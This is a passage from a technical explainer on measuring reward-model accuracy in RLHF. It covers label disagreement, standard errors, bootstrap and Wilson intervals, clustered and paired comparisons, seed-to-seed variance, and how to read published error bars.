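There is also evidence that some labels are mistakes. In the *Secrets of RLHF* report, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average scored the response the labeler had rejected higher, even though they had trained on that label. The team then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the human labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly supported the human label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where the scores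 most strongly contradicted it. Many of the human labels in the second group may be wrong, although GPT-4 and the reward models could also share a tendency to favor certain responses that those labelers did not.

Asking the same person twice helps separate differences in taste between people from each person's own inconsistency, because someone with a stable taste should make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of answers to their own questions and repeat the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in preference data comes from people's own inconsistency, even when they know what they wanted.

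A model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which a person agrees with their own earlier labels, since the same formula applies to two labels from one person. The reward model in that study reached 72.8% on pairs with a clear preference, close to the self-agreement rate of 73.9%. If the repeated pairs were typical, the highest accuracy a model can reach could be as high as 84.6%.

If people disagree because of random mistakes, collecting more labels per comparison and taking a majority vote removes most of the mistakes, and the measured accuracy of a good model rises. If they disagree because their tastes differ, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the split. Scoring a model against the majority then gives it full credit for choosing a response that only 51% of people prefer. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often score one response above the other by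 about as much when people disagree as when they agree. Log loss or a calibration test on the individual labels can detect this overconfidence, but pairwise accuracy cannot.

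## Uncertainty from a limited number of test comparisons

A test set contains a limited number of comparisons, and each label depends partly on who gave it. A reward model would therefore have a somewhat different accuracy on a second test set collected in the same way from the same group of people. This sampling error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and researchers can estimate its size from a single test set.

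### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a reward model agrees with the human label on a share $p$ of all the comparisons that researchers might have collected. Each comparison in the test set then counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 with probability $1-p$. The variance of one such result, meaning its average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent results add up, so the average of $n$ results has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Its square root is the standard error:

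$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers use the measured accuracy in its place. For a model that is right on 700 of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.4 points. With a large test set, the measured accuracy approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around $p$ and lands within 1.96 standard errors of it 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval in this example is therefore 70% ± 2.8 points. These are the values for other test sets at an accuracy of 70%:

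| Independent comparisons | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | ± 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ± 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | ± 2.0 points |
| 8,100 | 0.5 points | ± 1.0 points |
| 32,000 | 0.26 points | ± 0.5 points |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many comparisons. The accuracy itself has less effect on the interval. Compared with its value at 70% accuracy, the standard error is 9% larger at 50% accuracy and about a third smaller at 90%.

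Scores on parts of a benchmark can be much less precise than the overall score. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 37.2% on the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, which has 160 prompts, so the 95% interval for that score runs from about 30% to 45%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite population of similar questions. The resulting confidence interval applies only to accuracy in that population. It doesn't account for how accuracy would change if the pairs came from a different policy or the labels came from a different group of people.

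More labels per comparison also reduce the error, but less than using the same number of labels on new comparisons. Miller calculates this for a language model that answers each question several times. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a second answer to every question lowers the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions halves it. The same arithmetic applies to human labels, so a fixed number of labels gives the most precise accuracy estimate when each label goes to a new comparison. Researchers still need some repeated labels to estimate the accuracy ceiling.

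### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. For the model that was right on 700 of 1,000 comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 comparisons at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some comparisons come up two or three times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Compute the model's accuracy on this resample, which might be 68.9%.
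3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 accuracies as the standard error, and the range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile as the 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap requires only a record of which comparisons the reward model got right, so the model does not have to score anything again. For a plain accuracy, it gives almost the same result as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. It is more useful for scores without a simple formula, such as the RewardBench 2 total, which can be recomputed each time the prompts are resampled within each of the six domains.

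### Small test sets

Both methods can fail when the test set is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 test sets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, for models with true accuracies drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the standard formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

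The problem is easiest to see when accuracy is near 100%. If a model gets all 20 comparisons in a subset right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and so does the bootstrap, because every resample is also perfect. If the model gets 19 right, the formula's interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that performed well in their simulations. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every value of $p$ that is consistent with the observed accuracy, given the standard error that value would imply. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

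The choice of method matters less for a typical reward model accuracy. With 70 correct out of 100, the standard interval is 61.0% to 79.0% and the Wilson interval is 60.4% to 78.1%. Both are about 18 percentage points wide, so 100 comparisons give an imprecise estimate with either method. The Wilson interval is safer for small subsets and for scores near 0% or 100%.

### Comparisons that share a prompt

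The methods so far assume that each comparison is independent of the others. This is not true when labelers rank several responses to one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons this way and call them "very correlated". In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so a reward model that scores one bad response far too high can get up to eight comparisons wrong.

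Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two comparisons from the same prompt. It is 0 if getting one right reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if the model always gets both right or both wrong. With $m$ comparisons per prompt, each with variance $v$, the average for one prompt has the variance

$$\frac{mv + m(m-1)\rho v}{m^2} = \frac{v}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 36 comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 35 \times 0.1 = 4.5$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{4.5}$, or about 2.1, times as large. A test set of 3,600 comparisons from 100 prompts is then only as informative as 800 independent comparisons. At 70% accuracy, its standard error would be 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.8.

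An average correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it doesn't require any comparisons to be strongly correlated. Each of the 36 pairs shares a response with 14 of the other 35. If only pairs that share a response were correlated, a correlation of 0.25 between them would produce an average of 0.1.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much clustering matters in practice, using tests of language models rather than reward models. One of these tests was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. The standard deviation of the score across repeated draws of 100 problems was 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the problems came from only 10 templates, with 10 variants each. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed equally wide, so the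 share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74, so the design effect predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. It was actually about 3.5 times as large, mainly because 100 templates made up a large share of a limited pool, which made scores based on them unusually stable. In a second test, on programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04.

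### Standard errors that allow for clustering

In practice, researchers do not need to know $\rho$, because they can compute a cluster-robust standard error directly from the results. Miller recommends this whenever a test contains related questions. With $s_i$ equal to 1 if comparison $i$ was correct and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{s}$ for the overall accuracy, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{prompts}}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in prompt}} (s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

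The inner sum is a prompt's number of correct comparisons minus the number expected from the overall accuracy. At 70% accuracy, a prompt with 25 correct comparisons out of 36 has a sum of −0.2 and hardly affects the standard error. A prompt with all 36 correct has a sum of 10.8, or about 117 after squaring. The standard error is therefore large when a model does very well on some prompts and badly on others.

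Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the formula gave a standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. By the design effect formula, the MGSM result implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem.

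The table shows how much each of these correlations would increase the standard error if it also applied to reward model comparisons that share a prompt.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | 6 comparisons per prompt | 36 comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Programming tasks from one project | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.1 | The illustration above | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.28 | One problem in ten languages | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
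| 0.74 | Variants of one template | 2.2 times | 5.2 times |

Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so correcting them would require multiplying them by 1.7 to 2.5.

The bootstrap can also allow for clustering if it draws whole prompts instead of single comparisons. Chandrahas (2026) includes this version in *evalci*, a free software library for comparing models. This version works poorly when there are only a few clusters. In Qiu's experiments, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with 10. They never contained it with programming tasks from a single project, because there was only one cluster to draw. It worked much better to estimate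 the correlation from earlier data and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Between 93% and 98% of those intervals contained the true score.

Preference datasets usually have plenty of prompts but may have few labelers. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40, and the accuracy of their reward models fell from 72.4% to 69.6% on labelers excluded from training. If each labeler in a test set contributes 500 comparisons, a correlation of just 0.01 within a labeler's results gives a design effect of 6. Generalizing to other people therefore requires treating each labeler as a cluster, though this is unnecessary when measuring only how well a model predicts these particular 40 people.

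### Comparing two models on the same comparisons

If two reward models score independent test sets, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$. When both score the same comparisons, this formula usually overestimates the standard error, because a test set with many hard pairs lowers both accuracies and leaves the gap about the same.

A paired analysis takes this into account. Give each comparison a value of +1 if only model B is right, −1 if only model A is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the accuracy gap $\Delta$. Their squares are 1 on the share $d$ of comparisons where exactly one model is right, and 0 on the rest, so the variance is $d-\Delta^2$ and the standard error of the gap is

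$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

The more often two models succeed and fail on the same comparisons, the smaller $d$ is and the more precisely one can measure the gap between them. If the comparisons are clustered, one can add up these values within each prompt and apply the cluster-robust formula to the sums.

McNemar's test uses the same information to check whether a gap could be due to chance. It ignores the comparisons where both models are right or both are wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each remaining comparison is equally likely to favor either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The test computes how often fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For example, if two models differ on ten comparisons and one is right on eight, the probability is 11%, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Chandrahas calculates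 this probability exactly when there are fewer than 25 such comparisons and uses an approximation otherwise.

### A worked comparison of two OpenAI reward models

The summarization project provides enough numbers for a paired analysis, even without results for individual comparisons. On pairs of summaries by the small policy, Stiennon and colleagues report that the 1.3B reward model agreed with labelers 65.8 ± 2.0% of the time and the 6.7B model 70.8 ± 1.8%, where the ± figures are bootstrap standard errors. The gap is 5.0 points. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, its standard error is 2.7 points, which puts the gap 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

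The team also reports that the two reward models preferred the same summary in 78.8% of pairs. Each pair has only two summaries, so exactly one model matches the label when they disagree, and $d$ is therefore 21.2%. Only the 6.7B model was right on 13.1% of pairs, and only the 1.3B model was right on 8.1%, which gives the gap of 5.0 points.

The number of comparisons has to be inferred from the reported standard errors. The 1.3B model's accuracy implies about 560, the 6.7B model's about 640, and the agreement between the two models about 520. Rounding, the randomness of the bootstrap and pairs with more than one label could all explain why these numbers differ. With 560 comparisons, the paired standard error is

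$$\sqrt{\frac{0.212-0.05^2}{560}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points, which puts the gap 2.6 standard errors from zero. The other two estimates give 2.5 and 2.8. The 95% interval for the gap narrows from between −0.3 and 10.3 points to between 1.2 and 8.8 points. McNemar's test agrees: with 560 comparisons, the larger model would be the only correct one on about 73 and the smaller one on about 45, a split that chance would match or exceed about 1% of the time.

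The same calculation works for the other three sets of summaries. The last two columns show how many standard errors separate the gap from zero.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Accuracy gap | Inferred comparisons | Treated as independent | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, trained on human-written summaries | 5.0 points | 560 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 6.7B, trained on human-written summaries | 2.2 points | 1,750 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
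| 6.7B, trained further with human feedback | 4.9 points | 550 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 6.7B, trained on and summarizing news articles | 1.7 points | 1,240 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

None of the four gaps passes the threshold when the accuracies are treated as independent. In the paired analysis, the first and third pass, the second is borderline, and the gap on news summaries could still easily be due to chance. But all four gaps favor the larger model, and their average, weighted toward the more precise ones, is 2.8 points, or 3.7 standard errors from zero. These standard errors would be somewhat too small if several pairs came from the same post.

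### How many comparisons a small gap requires

The paired formula can also help researchers plan a test. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Miller gives a formula for this, which for paired accuracies becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

If two models disagree as often as OpenAI's did, detecting a five-point gap in accuracy takes about 660 comparisons, and detecting a two-point gap takes about 4,200. Doubling the training data in the summarization project raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 13,700 comparisons, or about 6,500 if the two models disagreed on only 10% of pairs.

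Comparing many models at once requires stronger evidence for each gap. Nine models form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would be expected to pass a 5% test by chance. Chandrahas examined nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were significant on their own, at 2.2 to 2.4 standard errors, but not after a correction for all 36 tests. The results for individual questions were not public, so the analysis had to treat the scores as independent. A paired analysis might have confirmed more of the gaps. Publishing which comparisons a reward model got right would let others run the more precise paired test.

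### Uncertainty about one trained model

All these methods treat the reward model as fixed. The bootstrap resamples the comparisons but never repeats the training, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy for the same weights. The analysis above is therefore evidence that OpenAI's particular 6.7B model was better than its 1.3B model, but it does not show how large the gap would be if the team trained both again with new seeds.

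Measuring the uncertainty from both training and a limited number of test comparisons requires several training runs and a large test set. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model three times to explain a reward model's scores, and each time used a paired bootstrap over the same 300 response pairs to compare its explanations with GPT-4o's. A judge could tell which response had scored higher more often from the trained model's explanations than from GPT-4o's, by 9.9, 8.4 and 9.5 points in the three runs. Each improvement had a 95% interval of roughly ± 3 points due to the limited number of pairs, while the differences between the three improvements reflect variation between training runs.

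An error bar can also reflect only the variation between training runs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 68.2 ± 0.6% for a standard reward model on MT-Bench, where 0.6 is the standard deviation over three runs. This leaves out the sampling error from the limited number of test comparisons, which would have a standard error of at least 0.8 points if the test used all of the roughly 3,300 human comparisons.

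## How much accuracy changes when the same model is trained again

Two reward models trained identically except for the random seed will usually have slightly different accuracies on the same test set. The size of the difference depends on which sources of randomness vary between the runs and on how many comparisons the test set contains.

### What differs between two training runs

The weights of the scoring layer start at random values. Huang and colleagues draw each one from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the list that the layer reads. For a list of 4,096 entries, the standard deviation is about 0.016. Early in training, the loss pushes the lists for preferred responses in the direction of these weights and the lists for rejected responses in the opposite direction, so a different draw changes how the whole network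 trains.

Some teams save memory with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small added matrices. Some of these matrices also start at random values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models rather than reward models, the random seed sets these values and the order of the training data.

Data order matters because a network learns from one small batch of comparisons at a time. Huang and colleagues made a single pass through 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,450 steps, and lowered the learning rate during training. A comparison can therefore change the weights more if it comes early than late.

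Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal numbers to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. This adds randomness separate from that of the data and the starting weights. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off, mainly because it interferes with the reinforcement learning that follows, so it adds no randomness to their results.

Two runs can differ even with the same seed. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order may depend on the processor or the number of machines. How a program pads texts to equal length can also matter. Huang and colleagues found that padding on the left instead of the right changed the average score of their 6.9B model by 0.0005. After training, a change this small can reverse only comparisons with margins near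 zero.

Small differences can grow during training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, describes an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of a network's starting weights made two runs disagree about as much as changing every source of randomness at once. Jordan obtained the same result, although it depended on the length of training. Of the earlier studies Jordan reviews, some found that starting weights had more effect than data order, and one found the opposite. Sensitivity to small changes may explain this disagreement. If any tiny disturbance is enough to change the course of training, removing one source of randomness leaves the others to produce nearly the full variation between runs.

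Accuracy also depends on the checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the team keeps. Malik and colleagues trained one starting model on the same data for one, two and three passes, and the reward models scored 60.0%, 63.5% and 61.9% on RewardBench 2. Each score comes from a single model, so part of these differences may come from the random seed.

### The pretraining run of the starting model

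Most studies keep the starting model fixed. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does so explicitly, to separate the randomness of preference training from that of pretraining, the much longer earlier training on general text. Its three seeds change only the order of the data and the starting weights of the linear head, and the standard deviations of its accuracy on reasoning tasks are 0.3 to 0.5 points. Such figures don't include variation from repeating the pretraining.

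The omitted variation can be large. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differ only in their pretraining seeds. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but after the same fine-tuning, their accuracy on examples unlike the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. The fine-tuning seed affected this accuracy much less, except in models on the border between success and failure. Accuracy on examples like the fine-tuning data did not predict which models would generalize.

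The best evidence for reward models comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The Google team pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 reward models at each size, on OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

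| Starting model | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 220M parameters | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 66.7 ± 0.7% |
| T5-large, 770M parameters | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 68.5 ± 0.4% |
| T5-XL, 3B parameters | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% |

The standard deviation of accuracy stayed below one point on data like the training data, even with new pretraining runs. The reward models differed more on other data, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

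Starting from a different model has a larger effect, though this is a change to the training recipe rather than variance between runs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports significant variation from this change alone. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model trained on a combination of two datasets scored 68.2% when it started from Tulu 3 SFT (8B) and 73.3% when it started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct (7B).

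### Measured spreads

Huang and colleagues trained reward models with four seeds at each of three model sizes. They also used four seeds for the earlier supervised training, so the spread may include some variation in the starting models. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on all the Reddit comparisons in the validation set, on three of the labeling batches, and on the news summaries.

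| Comparisons | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Reddit summaries | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 68.9 ± 0.4% |
| Batch 11 | 50.8 ± 1.0% | 60.3 ± 0.4% | 65.3 ± 2.1% |
| Batch 14 | 57.7 ± 3.1% | 58.8 ± 1.0% | 63.4 ± 1.1% |
| Batch 18 | 73.3 ± 1.5% | 74.1 ± 2.5% | 77.1 ± 1.1% |
| All news summaries | 62.7 ± 1.3% | 66.5 ± 1.0% | 68.6 ± 0.3% |

On the full set of Reddit summaries, the accuracy gaps between model sizes are 4.1 and 2.0 points, many times the standard deviations, so the choice of random seed cannot explain them. A spread of two or three points on a single batch can hide gaps this large.

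Accuracy can also vary more from run to run on subsets of the comparisons than it does overall. Across four seeds of the 1B model on news summaries, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 4 and 14 points at each of the labelers' confidence marks but only 1.3 points overall. If accuracy at different marks had varied independently, the overall standard deviation would have been at least 2.2 points. This suggests that runs gained accuracy at some marks and lost it at others, although four seeds are too few to be sure.

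Few papers from 2025 and 2026 give a seed spread for reward models. These are some that do, or that list enough results to calculate one:

| Work | What was repeated | Runs | Test | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Training from Tulu 3 8B SFT | 2 | RewardBench 2 | 0.6 points |
| Malik and colleagues | Training from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 | RewardBench 2 | 0.7 points |
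| Yang and colleagues | Training of a standard reward model | 3 | MT-Bench | 0.6 points |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Choice of training pairs by a fixed rule | 5 | RewardBench 2 | 1.1 points |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Choice of training pairs with random sampling | 5 | RewardBench 2 | 2.5 points |

The two figures for Malik and colleagues each come from a pair of models with the same listed settings. One pair scored 60.0% and 59.1%, and the other scored 72.9% and 71.9%. The figures measure run-to-run variance only if nothing else differed within each pair. Another table in the same paper gives slightly different scores for the same models, with differences of up to 0.6 points across all 17 models it lists. Rounding differences between machines or a small change to the benchmark between the two measurements could have caused this.

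*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents a method for choosing which pairs of responses a language model will label. Repeating it with a new seed can change the training data as well as the training, so its spread includes more sources of variation than that of an ordinary rerun. The paper attributes the larger spread, 2.5 points, to random sampling. That is plausible, but with five runs each, two equally variable methods would have a ratio of spreads at least this uneven about 14% of the time.

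Other papers report the range between the lowest and highest accuracy across seeds instead of a standard deviation. *Poolwise* (2026) does this for reward models trained with five seeds on the HelpSteer data. For normally distributed results, the range is on average 2.3 times the standard deviation with five runs and 1.7 times with three. A range of 1.2 points over five seeds therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

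### How well a few seeds determine the spread

A standard deviation from a handful of runs is itself a rough estimate. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $k$ runs and $\sigma$ the value that a very large number of runs would give. If the accuracies are normally distributed, $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$:

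| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 times the estimate | 32 times the estimate |
| 3 | 0.52 times | 6.3 times |
| 4 | 0.57 times | 3.7 times |
| 5 | 0.60 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.69 times | 1.8 times |
| 25 | 0.78 times | 1.4 times |

Huang and colleagues' estimate of 0.4 points for their 6.9B model is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.5 points. Their estimates rise with model size, from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4, but this is weak evidence that larger models vary more. If the 1B and 6.9B models were equally variable, estimates from four runs of each would still differ by a factor of two or more 28% of the time.

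If the true spread is similar at all three sizes, pooling the 12 runs gives a more precise estimate of it. The average of the three variances corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.31 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 25 models in each row of Eisenstein and colleagues' table give a less precise estimate of the spread than 25 independent runs would, because each group of five shares a pretraining run.

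### Why small test sets exaggerate the spread

Two reward models can be equally accurate in general and still score differently on a particular test set. Suppose two runs choose different responses on a share $d$ of comparisons. If they are equally good, the true gap is zero, and the paired standard error of their difference in accuracy over $n$ independent comparisons reduces to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

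The difference in accuracy between two runs has twice the variance of a single run's accuracy, so the accuracies of many runs would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2n}$.

OpenAI's 1.3B and 6.7B reward models chose different summaries in 21.2% of pairs. Two runs of the same recipe probably disagree less often than that. With a disagreement rate of 15%, equally good runs would vary as follows:

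| Comparisons | Typical difference between two runs | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 3,300 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

These values could account for much of the spread in the table of recent results. MT-Bench has roughly 3,300 comparisons, so testing on all of them would give a standard deviation of about 0.5 points even if every run were equally good. Yang and colleagues measured 0.6. RewardBench 2 averages the scores of six domains, which gives extra weight to the small ones. Applying the formula to each domain, and treating the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy, gives a typical difference between two runs of about 1.1 points. The two pairs of models from Malik and colleagues differed by 0.9 and 1.0 points on RewardBench 2, but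 by only 0.1 and 0.2 points on the 16,038 human votes of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a much larger test.

Jordan tested this explanation by training 60,000 image classifiers with the same recipe but different seeds. Their accuracy on 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 expected if each run made its errors independently from image to image. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other half.

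For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan also derives an approximation: the variance across runs is about the error rate divided by $2n$. This assumes that two runs disagree as often as one run is wrong. The approximation worked well on 511 image tasks but would probably overestimate the variance for reward models, because runs that all choose the more popular response are wrong together whenever a labeler preferred the other one. Counting how often the runs disagree is safer.

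With that count, one can estimate how much the runs really differ in quality. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured accuracies and $\bar d$ the average disagreement between pairs of runs, then

$$\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 \approx s^2 - \frac{\bar d}{2n}.$$

If the disagreement rate were 15%, the formula would reduce Yang and colleagues' 0.6 points to a real standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The estimate is rough with so few runs and can come out negative. The formula also subtracts too little if many comparisons share a prompt, because a model's errors on those comparisons tend to occur together.

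Some settings do produce real differences between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two early language models, BERT-base and the larger BERT-large, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-base's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, of which Jordan attributes only 0.21 to real differences in quality. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the spread was real. Real differences were also larger when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. Both exceptions are relevant to reward models because developers make them by fine-tuning language models and often test them on responses from unfamiliar policies.

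If runs are equally good, noise from the limited test set cannot push the standard deviation of their accuracy above the ordinary sampling error, and it reaches that level only if every comparison is equally likely to go wrong in each run. A larger spread therefore points to real differences between runs, unless related questions make errors occur together. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports variation between runs about twice as large as the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. Whether a seed that does well on one test set also does well on another depends on the model and the measurement. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which measures a network's provable resistance to small changes in its input, reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.46 between the same seeds' results on different test sets. The corresponding correlation for ordinary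 accuracy in Jordan's work was 0.03.

### Reporting the best of several seeds

Choosing the best run raises the reported accuracy even if all runs are equally good. If accuracies are normally distributed, the expected increase over the average run depends only on the number of seeds and the standard deviation. The last two columns show this increase for the standard deviation of Huang and colleagues' 6.9B model and for the smaller of the two standard deviations in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

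| Seeds tried | Expected increase | With a spread of 0.4 points | With a spread of 1.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 standard deviations | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

If a team uses the same data to choose a model and report its accuracy, the reported figure includes the full increase in the table, but only part of that increase carries over to new comparisons. The chosen model's expected advantage on new data is the increase multiplied by $\sigma_{\text{real}}^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the total standard deviation on the data used for choosing and $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is the standard deviation of the real differences between seeds. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.8 points and $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is 0.4 points, the best of ten seeds will look 1.2 points better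 than average but will be only 0.3 points better on new comparisons.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that the best of many runs scored substantially higher on validation data than expected from a single run, especially on small datasets. But in Jordan's experiment with BERT-base, the 15% of runs that scored highest on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data.

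Malik and colleagues still select models this way. For each combination of starting model and training data, they report the best reward model "across hyperparameters and seeds", judged on RewardBench 2 itself. They report 72.8% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on both datasets, but the average of the two runs with the same listed settings is about half a point lower. Their best models from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B also differ by at most half a point (68.2%, 68.7% and 68.7%), so the scores are too close to establish which version is the best starting point.

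Stiennon and colleagues also kept the best of three to ten seeds, but they chose it on posts left out of their published evaluations, so luck on those posts did not inflate the published accuracies. They used only high-confidence labels for this choice, with a different threshold for each labeler, so that the remaining labels would agree with the researchers' own choices about 80% of the time. The selected model may still have been somewhat better than a typical run. If the seeds' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, all of it from real differences between the models, the expected advantage would be 0.3 points with three seeds and 0.6 with ten. Someone who repeated the training with the same method and a single seed would then expect an accuracy up to about 0.6 points below the published one.

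## What the plus-or-minus in a published accuracy means

In a result such as 69.1 ± 0.6%, the 0.6 may be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. It may be calculated from several training runs or from one model's results on the test comparisons. For the same experiment, the largest of these figures can be seven times the smallest.

### The same five runs in different forms

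Suppose a team trains a reward model with five seeds and tests each version on the same 2,000 independent comparisons. The accuracies are 68.2%, 68.9%, 69.1%, 69.4% and 69.9%, which average 69.1%. The team could print any of these results:

| What the ± stands for | Calculation | Printed result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the runs | 0.63 | 69.1 ± 0.6% |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.63 / √5 = 0.28 | 69.1 ± 0.3% |
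| 95% interval for the mean, normal distribution | 1.96 × 0.28 = 0.55 | 69.1 ± 0.6% |
| 95% interval for the mean, t distribution | 2.78 × 0.28 = 0.78 | 69.1 ± 0.8% |
| Bootstrap standard error over comparisons, middle run only | about 1.03 | 69.1 ± 1.0% |
| 95% bootstrap interval over comparisons, middle run only | about 2.03 | 69.1 ± 2.0% |

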